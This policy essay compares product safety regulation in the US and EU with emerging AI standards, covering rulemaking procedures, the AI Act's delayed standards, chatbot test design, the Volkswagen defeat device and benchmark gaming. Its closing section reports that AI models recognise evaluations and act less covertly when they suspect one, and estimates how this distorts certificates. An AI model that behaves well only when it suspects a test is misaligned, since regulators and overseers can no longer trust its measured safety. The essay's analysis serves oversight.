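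Safety standards may also make parents less careful. W. Kip Viscusi (1984) studied the child-resistant caps that the US required on aspirin from 1972, and found no significant drop in aspirin poisonings that the caps could explain. Poisonings from other painkillers rose. Viscusi called this a "lulling effect", in which parents trusted the caps or found them so awkward that they left bottles open. But Gregory Rodgers (1996), an economist at CPSC, later examined deaths from prescription medicines and estimated that the caps had cut the death rate among young children by up to 45%, equivalent to about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992. The two studies measured different outcomes for different drugs, so they can both be right. A parent who buys a chatbot account labelled safe for teenagers could likewise trust the label too much.

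A required device can also cause harm. Air bags had saved almost 43,000 people by 2012, according to Kahane, but the early designs endangered children in the front seat, and manufacturers had to redesign them.

### The conditions behind the successes

Several traits made cars and magnets easier to regulate, the most basic being that inspectors can measure their hazards. A laboratory can test the strength of a magnet or the force on a crash dummy and get much the same result each time.

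The injuries were also traceable, because police record fatal crashes and magnets show up on X-rays. Even so, hospital notes did not identify the type of magnet product in about three-quarters of cases, so harms that leave no physical object may be even harder to trace to a product.

A steering column's design doesn't change after the car is sold, so a test of one car holds for others of the same model, and NHTSA could compare one model year with the next. Slow adoption also gave NHTSA years of crashes to study before a technology became mandatory. Buyers could get electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, from 1998, but the requirement took effect only between 2009 and 2012. However, slow adoption also delayed the benefits. In 2012, every new car had the system, but only 20% of cars on the road did.

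Finally, a regulator can keep track of a few large manufacturers, but magnet sellers became much harder to follow once they moved online. In 2018, a CPSC contractor found 69 sellers of magnet sets on internet platforms. Two years later, nine of them were still selling the sets there, and 29 new sellers had appeared.

Robotaxis come closest to meeting these conditions. Crashes are measurable and usually traceable, few companies operate the cars, and fleets have grown city by city. The main exception is the software, which the company can change overnight. AI toys meet the conditions as physical objects, since a laboratory can check a battery or a loose magnet. But their conversation is harder to test, and the model behind it can change after the toy is sold.

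Chatbots fare worst. A handful of companies run the most popular ones, which helps, but many smaller firms build companion apps on top of existing models. Dependence and delusion are hard to measure and to trace to a product, and ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in less than four years. Fast updates give chatbots one advantage over cars. A proven fix could reach every user in days, while safer car designs spread as old cars wear out. The A/B tests that companies already run could also show far sooner than crash records did whether a fix works, if they measure harm as well as use.

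## How a mandatory standard is written

In the United States, a government agency usually writes a mandatory safety standard itself and may have to defend it in court. In the European Union, legislators set broad requirements and private standards bodies supply most of the technical detail. American delays tend to come before a rule exists, while European delays can also come after a law has passed, when companies know they have a duty but not exactly how to meet it.

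### The American procedure

An agency may start work because Congress orders it to, because an outside group petitions for a rule, or because injury data or an investigation points to a problem. For the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* then lays down these steps:

1. CPSC may publish an advance notice that names the product and the risk and lists the options. People have 30 to 60 days to comment, and anyone may submit an existing standard or a plan to write one.
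2. CPSC publishes the text of a proposed rule, with a preliminary analysis of its costs and benefits and of who would bear them.
3. People comment in writing, and CPSC must also give them a chance to speak.
4. CPSC either makes the findings that the law demands and issues a final rule, or withdraws the proposal.
5. The rule takes effect, normally 30 to 180 days later, and covers only products made after that date.

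The statute allows 12 months between the advance notice and the proposal, and 60 days between the proposal and the final rule. CPSC can extend either period for good cause. For the 2014 magnet rule, the second period lasted 25 months.

The hardest part of writing a mandatory standard is making the required findings. CPSC must find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that it is the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk. To ban a product, CPSC must also find that no feasible standard would protect the public. To stop toys from holding open-ended conversations with children, for example, it would have to explain why a milder requirement, such as a filter on certain subjects, would leave too much risk.

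The White House also reviews significant rules. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies such as NHTSA, the road safety agency, send their drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which normally has up to 90 days to review each one and can send it back. Independent agencies such as CPSC were exempt until February 2025, when President Trump ordered them to submit their drafts too.

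Opponents can then challenge the final rule in a federal appeals court, which checks whether substantial evidence supports the findings. The court that struck down the magnet rule in 2016 held that CPSC had not adequately supported its findings on the risk of injury and the public's need for the product. It did not decide that the magnets were safe. Losing such a case gives an agency good reason to spend longer on its analysis next time.

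NHTSA follows a similar sequence under its own statute. It may receive hundreds of thousands of comments on a proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service. If it then changes the proposal in a way the public could not have anticipated, it must publish a second notice and take comments again. NHTSA has told Congress that it sometimes needs complex technical research to get enough data to meet the legal tests.

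Congress can shorten this process. In 2008 it told CPSC to issue mandatory standards for two categories of durable nursery products every six months, each at least as strict as the existing voluntary standard. It let CPSC use ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking to do so.

### How a voluntary standard can stop a mandatory one

CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to follow it. Manufacturers can use this duty at several points in the procedure. If they submit a finished standard after the advance notice and it meets both conditions, CPSC must end the rulemaking. If they submit only a plan, CPSC cannot propose its own rule without explaining why the plan is unlikely to produce an adequate standard within a reasonable time. If they have adopted a standard by the time of the final rule, CPSC can issue the rule only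 if it finds that the standard is inadequate or that too few companies will comply.

Suppose an industry expects a mandatory rule to cost it $100 million and thinks the rule has a 30% chance of surviving all these steps. The expected cost is $30 million, so the industry gains from any voluntary standard that costs less than that and is strong enough to end the rulemaking. If the agency loses staff or a court case, the rule's chance of surviving falls, and the industry has less reason to offer a demanding standard.

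CPSC also has reasons to accept a voluntary standard, which can be in place sooner than a mandatory rule and avoids a court challenge. A moderate standard that companies follow may prevent more injuries than a strict rule that never takes effect. But the law sets no numerical threshold for "adequately reduce" or "substantial compliance", so CPSC can accept a weak standard, and an industry can argue that a weak one is enough.

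Congress has limited the opportunities for delay. Since 1990, CPSC has been able to end a rulemaking only if the standards organisation has given the voluntary standard final approval, though the standard need not have taken effect. CPSC also cannot reject a petition on the basis of an unfinished standard, and it must monitor whether companies comply with the standards it relies on.

With garage doors, Congress made the threat of regulation more credible by setting a deadline. According to notes in the U.S. Code, it gave Underwriters Laboratories until 1 June 1992 to require an additional device to keep the doors from trapping people. If the company missed that date, CPSC had to start its own rulemaking and finish by 31 October, so the industry could still write the requirement but could not avoid one by waiting.

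### The European procedure

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act, for instance, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but does not specify what level is appropriate for software that sorts job applications. A harmonised standard is supposed to help a company work out that level and show that its system meets it.

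The European Commission starts by sending a request to one or more of the three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. At CEN and CENELEC, a committee of experts nominated mainly by national standards organisations writes the draft. The committee works by consensus, meaning that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. This doesn't require unanimity, but a determined minority can still hold up a draft. A public enquiry follows, in which anyone may comment and the national organisations vote. They usually hold a second, formal vote before publication.

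A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission described the checklist for this assessment in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The standard must agree with the law and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. It should also set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. That last criterion fits the AI Act awkwardly, because the Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system.

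After the Commission cites a standard, a national government or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. It cannot rewrite the technical content, but if a standard is deficient or missing, it can issue its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity.

### The AI Act's missing standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, almost 14 months before the Act's final text was published. The committee missed the first deadline, April 2025. The Commission then updated the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which the committee also missed.

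In February 2025, before the first deadline passed, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found faults in the level of technical detail, the structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

A year later, most of the work was still unfinished. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry by January 2026. The drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality and bias had not yet reached that stage. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could be published after a successful enquiry without the second vote, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The quality management standard came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request. The others were still in development that month, according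 to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind the large chatbots. It refers their makers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

On 19 November 2025, less than a year before the high-risk rules were due to take effect, the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the rules would start to apply after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, or by final dates if it never did (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Legislators dropped the link to the Commission's confirmation and kept the final dates.

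| High-risk systems | Original start | Start under the proposal | Start under the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

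The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council of the European Union (2026), where national governments vote, approved them on 29 June. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the Official Journal dates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to 8 July and published it on 24 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the original deadline for the listed uses.

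### Why the drafting took so long

The Commission originally gave the committee 23 months to write a whole set of standards, although a single European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). For the first 14 months, the drafters did not have the final text of the law.

Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, blames the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Smith also points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice. Standards committees usually choose among methods that engineers have already tried, but parts of this committee's task were closer to research.

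The committee could not adopt existing international standards as they were either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covered management systems for AI, but the Commission rejected it as a basis for the AI Act's quality management duty. The standard mainly addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could meet the standard by managing its own exposure to lawsuits over a credit-scoring system, without adequately protecting rejected applicants.

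The technology also changed while the committee was working. Nannini, Smith and colleagues describe surveys of attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. These surveys appeared too late to be reflected in the January 2026 cybersecurity draft. Drafters can keep revising the text to include such findings, which delays the standard, or publish one that is already partly out of date.

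European standards on other subjects have also run late. Smith notes that the revision of the main cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. New cybersecurity duties for radio equipment had no harmonised standards until 2025, and without them nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products and software, has a similar timing problem. The European Commission requested standards in February 2025, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to its *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 21 months, compared with about 41 for the first AI standard, but the Cyber Resilience Act standard covers only general principles. More than 30 standards are in preparation, including detailed ones for products such as routers and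 password managers, and the Act's main duties apply from December 2027.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the standards system that it expects to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let other organisations contribute in urgent or specialised cases, and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications. Four years would still be far too slow for chatbots, which can change several times a year, so they need standards that apply to each new version without a redraft.

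### Who writes the standards

Companies pay many of the experts who write the rules for their products. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates European AI standards. The group identified 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

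The European Commission has given two different accounts of who sits on the committee. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the campaign group had not counted everyone. In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire the committee circulated in March 2025.

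Both figures could be right. The questionnaire relied on experts' descriptions of themselves, so it might count a self-employed consultant as "independent" while the campaign group counts the same person as corporate. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the membership list on the committee's platform shows only which national standards organisation appointed each expert.

A headcount is a poor measure of influence. Drafting takes months of meetings, and a large company can pay staff to attend them all, while a small charity may struggle to send anyone. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, finds that civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from developing countries lack the money and time to take part. The EU pays some of the costs of organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the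 environment, and all four groups follow JTC 21's work. Some have real power there. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and experts from ANEC, the consumer body, sit in every working group.

The Commission defends industry's role by saying that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument on questions such as how to measure a system's error rate, since a committee without practitioners could easily write a test that nobody can run. It is much weaker on how many errors to accept, because the ISO/IEC definition of tolerable risk refers to the values of society, and an engineer at a software company has no special knowledge of those. This weakness matters more under the AI Act, because its standards deal with discrimination and other fundamental rights, which harmonised standards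 had not explicitly covered before.

None of these figures shows that companies have weakened the standards. To establish that, someone would have to compare successive drafts and see who asked for each change. Outsiders cannot do this because the committee's minutes and working drafts are not public, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who else took part. The Commission argues that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members, the national standards organisations, sell the standards. It also argues that a 2024 judgment by the EU's top court, which requires public access to harmonised standards, does not extend to drafts.

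The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. Her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the court did not decide whether the public should see minutes and lists of participants. In November, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). At least some of the secrecy looks unnecessary, since ETSI already publishes mature drafts of its standards for the Cyber Resilience Act.

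### The dispute over the postponement

Supporters of the delay argue that companies should not have to obey requirements before anyone has explained them in technical terms. The amending regulation says that late standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The burden is heaviest for small firms, which cannot afford lawyers and engineers to interpret the requirements themselves. SMEunited, which represents them, wanted the start date to depend on standards and official guidance being available, according to Niestadt. Telecommunications companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place.

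Consumer and civil society groups opposed the change. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and to other parts of the package, such as weaker duties on staff training. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. An assessment would normally have weighed these savings against the harm to people whom high-risk systems treat unfairly during the delay.

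Some critics think the law itself needed to change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

The case for a short delay was reasonable. Without an agreed test, two companies could spend heavily on compliance and still reach different conclusions about what the law required, and inspectors would have struggled to tell which was right. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so compliance was possible without them. The EU could have started with the duties that need little technical detail, such as keeping records and assigning a person to oversee the system, and postponed only the rest.

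The Commission's proposal linked the start of the rules to the standards, and dropping that link was an improvement. Each month of delay in the committee could have given companies another month without the rules, up to the final date, so companies that help write the standards would have had a reason to go slowly. With fixed dates, a late standard leaves them less time to prepare.

The new timetable is still tight. Even if all the remaining standards had appeared by the end of 2026, companies would have had only 11 months to apply them before the rules for listed uses began. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

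## Turning a safety duty into a test, and products built to pass it

Europe's AI standards are late partly because their drafters have to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something an inspector can check. An enforceable test needs a defined input, a measured output and a pass mark, and two laboratories testing the same product must get the same result. A braking test has all these features, but a test of a chatbot's behaviour can have them only in a weaker form. Companies can also design a product to do well in any test whose conditions they know.

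### The braking test as a model

The US brake standard defines the input closely. Besides the speed, the road's grip and the force on the pedal, it specifies the temperature of the brakes at the start, between 65 and 100 °C. The output is the stopping distance, and the threshold is 70 metres. For cars too slow for a test at 100 km/h, a formula gives the longest permitted distance S, in metres, at a speed of V km/h:

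S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

The term 0.10V is the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds, while the brakes build up force. The other term corresponds to a steady deceleration of 6.43 m/s². At 100 km/h the two terms add up to 10 + 60 = 70 metres.

The Vehicle Safety Act requires that every vehicle standard "be stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court took this to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that those results must come from instrument readings rather than people's opinions. The court rejected part of an early crash standard because NHTSA had not specified the test dummy precisely enough, so two dummies could both meet the specification and still give different readings.

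An objective test covers only part of safety. For example, a car that stops in 70 metres can still hit a child who runs out 40 metres ahead. The Act's definitions (also on govinfo) describe a vehicle safety standard as a minimum standard for performance.

### Writing the same test for a chatbot

Suppose a legislature requires that a chatbot "does not encourage self-harm". An agency might turn that duty into the following test.

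| Part of the test | Brakes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 km/h, known grip, limited pedal force | 1,000 scripted conversations with a distressed user, with ten answers in each |
| Measured output | Stopping distance | Number of conversations in which a judge finds encouragement |
| Threshold | 70 metres | No more than one |
| Product | A production car | A named model version with default settings |

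Scripts give every chatbot the same input, but a scripted user cannot react to the answers, so the exchange soon stops making sense. A second language model could play the user and respond naturally, but then no two chatbots would face the same conversation. Publishing the scripts would also let companies train on them, but if the agency keeps them secret, companies cannot run the test before release, which makes self-certification difficult.

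The length of the conversation can decide the result. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of encouraging self-harm, the chance that a conversation with n answers contains at least one such answer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This is about 0.1% for ten answers and 2% for 200. The same chatbot would be at the limit in the agency's test and at 20 times the limit in a long evening's conversation. The true difference could be larger. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can degrade in long conversations.

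Someone must also judge the answers, and experts disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated answers from the company's models agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. A language model is a cheaper and more consistent judge, but it also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, a flawless chatbot will appear to fail in about five of every 1,000 conversations and will fail the test. People can review the flagged conversations to remove false alarms, but this won't catch the harmful ones the model missed.

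A company could also pass by making the chatbot end every conversation that mentions sadness, which might leave a desperate user worse off. The agency would therefore also need to measure whether the chatbot offers suitable help. Similarly, the brake standard limits how long a wheel may lock, so a carmaker cannot achieve a short stop by letting the car skid.

Chance affects whether a chatbot passes the agency's test. One that fails in exactly one conversation per 1,000 would pass only 74% of the time, and one that fails twice as often would pass 41% of the time. If the test used 10,000 conversations and allowed ten failures, the worse chatbot would pass only about 1% of the time. Software can run 10,000 conversations cheaply, so this is the easiest problem to solve.

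Deciding how many failures to accept is much harder. OpenAI estimated in the same publication that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion users. If each had one such conversation a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would affect 1,500 people weekly. No sample can prove that the rate is zero, so the agency would have to publicly defend a rate above zero.

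Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested, so the law would have to require a new test after each significant change, such as a new model or a changed system prompt. A company could run an automated test overnight before every update.

The agency could therefore write a usable test, but it would measure a failure rate in chosen situations, with a margin of error. OpenAI already runs a similar test. In its automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The test can evidently distinguish a better version from a worse one, but OpenAI chose the conversations, the definition of good behaviour and the judge. A mandatory test would need someone independent to make those choices.

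### Requirements without a pass mark

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical minimums. It requires the instructions for use to declare a product's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, so buyers can compare products (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which suggests that good ones were missing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

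A single number would not suit every product. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. In a video filter for children, letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking an acceptable one. A shop that uses AI to spot thieves may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves.

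Tamponi and colleagues also compare two systems that look for disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system on images deliberately altered to mislead it. They trained the tuberculosis system on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A system could pass either of these tests and still fail the other.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that standards may be unable to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects them instead to require each provider to justify the metrics and thresholds it chooses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can give enough direction for this, and warn that compliance could be superficial. They propose adding detailed standards for each field and a shared collection of test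 methods that standards bodies could update quickly.

For now, Europe has a finished standard only for quality management. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and quality management as separate subjects in the Commission's request for standards. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, three months before it took effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that it "changes everything". The standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An inspector can usefully examine these, but cannot learn from the standard how often a system may be wrong. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, should come closer to a test, since it is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure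 achieves its aim.

American regulators have kept their tests but have not yet extended them to automated driving. In a March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) lists three planned proposals to adapt its standards to automated vehicles without manual controls. They cover lights, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and the gear-shift interlock. The proposals would keep the required level of safety, but none would test how the software drives.

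The same report treats driving as a research subject. NHTSA is studying simulation, closed-course tests, and augmented reality that mixes real and virtual objects. It is also developing independent trip recorders to check what happened on the road. The list of rulemakings includes only those that changed in the second half of 2025, so the agency may have plans for a driving test that do not appear there. NHTSA has granted Zoox, an American manufacturer, an exemption that covers all the purpose-built robotaxis the company runs on public roads.

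Regulators can test driving one manoeuvre at a time. NHTSA's 2024 standard on automatic emergency braking specifies track tests with a dummy pedestrian. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, judges whether a crash was avoidable by comparing the system with a model driver. That driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to react, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further, providing for what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes as effectively a driving test for vehicles. The Act's benchmark is a "careful and competent" human driver, which regulators still have to translate into measurements.

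### A system that certified itself

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system they had developed themselves, without a harmonised standard. The system recognises emotions in faces, a use that the AI Act classes as high-risk. It recreates the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. For the assessment, they used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions, including fairness, reliability and transparency.

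The original model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the model looked mediocre but usable. Technical testing then showed that its average confidence was only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers, was 1.38, and the maximum for four answers is 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). The model therefore treated all four emotions as almost equally likely. The earlier documentation had focused on accuracy, so this fault had not been visible.

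The developers rebuilt the model, added images and labelled the faces by apparent sex, race and age group. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The developers concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. But its accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, and 54.89% for blurred images. The system would have failed if the 60% minimum had applied to each age group or type of image.

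Autischer and colleagues are open about these choices. They could not find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, and they note that other uses would require a better result. They left out four of the six dimensions because they lacked time, even though they had rated some of those at the same medium level of risk. A company under pressure to release a product could make the same choices and be less open about them. The certificate had no legal force because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

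### How far a process standard can go

The self-certification also shows why some people defend process standards. The questionnaire made the developers investigate problems that a simple accuracy requirement would have missed, and they fixed several of them. A process standard can cover products not yet invented, and it still applies after an update because it governs how the company makes each version.

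Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. An inspector can then check whether a company lowered its pass mark after seeing the results, even if the law doesn't set one. The JRC adds that companies should have to show through testing that their safety measures work.

Reed and colleagues identify a deeper weakness in most regulation, which relies on companies to identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and improve the safeguards. This assumes that somebody in the company can foresee and control the risks. An AI agent chooses its own means of reaching a goal, so its actions are hard to predict. Knowledge of its weaknesses may also be split between the developer of the model, the firm that adapted it and the firm that uses it. Microsoft funded this research, but the proposal to hold AI suppliers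 responsible alongside their customers hardly favours Microsoft, which is itself a supplier.

A process standard doesn't guarantee good decisions either. It might have required OpenAI to record its testers' doubts about the sycophantic update of April 2025 and justify the release, but OpenAI could still have released the update while complying with the standard.

Process standards work best for finding unknown hazards. Once a harm is known and measurable, regulators should add a performance test. Sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm are now understood well enough to test for, even though the tests would be imperfect.

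### Volkswagen's defeat device

A performance test can also fail if the product behaves differently during the test than in normal use. Starting in 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that fully controlled emissions only under test conditions. Regulators call this a defeat device, and US law already banned such devices.

In the official laboratory test, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds and hardly moves the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued on 18 September 2015. When these readings matched the test, the software selected a setting that met the emissions limits. On the road it switched to another setting,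 which let out 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

Customers had no reason to complain, since a driver cannot feel nitrogen oxides and the harm falls mostly on other people. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions when they tested three diesel cars in normal driving, with portable measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the tests. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

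The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that December. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted to using the device in September 2015, after the EPA and California had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

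The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines. A second, in November 2015, covered cars with larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. In total, about 590,000 cars were affected in the United States and 11 million worldwide. For roughly six years, regulators had certified the cars as clean based on the official test. A small study on ordinary roads revealed that they emitted more in normal driving.

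### The gap between laboratory and road

Carmakers had little need for illegal software to produce inaccurate fuel figures in Europe. The old laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes and allowed 26 seconds to accelerate from 0 to 50 km/h, far longer than most drivers take. The rules also let manufacturers choose favourable conditions, such as a warm laboratory and a fully charged battery.

ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2018) compared official fuel consumption figures with the fuel that more than a million cars used in practice. Real consumption exceeded the official figure by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and 39% for those in 2017. Over the same period, the official average for carbon dioxide from new cars fell by 30%, from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding the gap to each figure gives a fall of only 10%, from roughly 184 to 165 grams, which suggests that about two-thirds of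 the official reduction did not occur on the road.

The EU began replacing its laboratory test for fuel consumption with a longer and faster one in September 2017. This narrowed the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption, but the gap then began to widen again. A later ICCT analysis of German drivers' fuel records found a gap of 7.7% for cars from 2018 and 14.1% for cars from 2022. The new test evidently became less accurate as manufacturers learned to work with it.

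For nitrogen oxides, the EU added a test on public roads, also from September 2017. Traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, so software cannot simply match a published speed pattern. In exchange for this realism, legislators accepted a looser threshold. New diesel models could at first emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. This was still much stricter in practice, because ICCT had measured 15 modern diesel cars on the road in 2014 and found average emissions of about seven times the laboratory limit.

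Since 2021 new cars in the EU have also had to carry a meter that records their actual fuel use. The European Commission's first results, in 2024, showed that petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, mainly because people charged them less often than the test assumed. The EU has since tightened that assumption. Regulators can use the meter data to correct the test, although the meters cannot prevent a misleading certificate.

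### Benchmarks and models that suspect a test

AI companies compete on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and some models do better on the published questions than on new ones. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models showed little change. Much of this gap may be accidental, because benchmark questions circulate on the internet and end up in training data. A certifier would still need new questions and have to keep them private until after the test.

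A company can also submit a version that customers never get. In April 2025 Meta entered a Llama 4 model tuned for conversation on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It ranked second, but the public version later ranked 32nd. Meta was not obliged to submit the public version, but in a safety test, a certificate for a different version would not show users that theirs is safe. NHTSA avoids this problem by buying its test cars from dealers, and an inspector of AI products could likewise test them through an ordinary customer account.

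Testing through an ordinary account does not solve the problem if the model can detect from the conversation that it may be under test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

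That figure alone does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to behave better during tests, but a model could do so without anyone programming it to. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found causal evidence that awareness of an evaluation made other models less likely to act covertly against their instructions.

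A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a certificate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time in the laboratory, the inspector will measure

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.18%

If the model suspects a test only 5% of the time in ordinary use, the true rate there will be about 1.9%, 11 times the rate measured in the laboratory. If it suspects a test equally often in both settings, the distortion disappears. Certifiers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use and in the laboratory, and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

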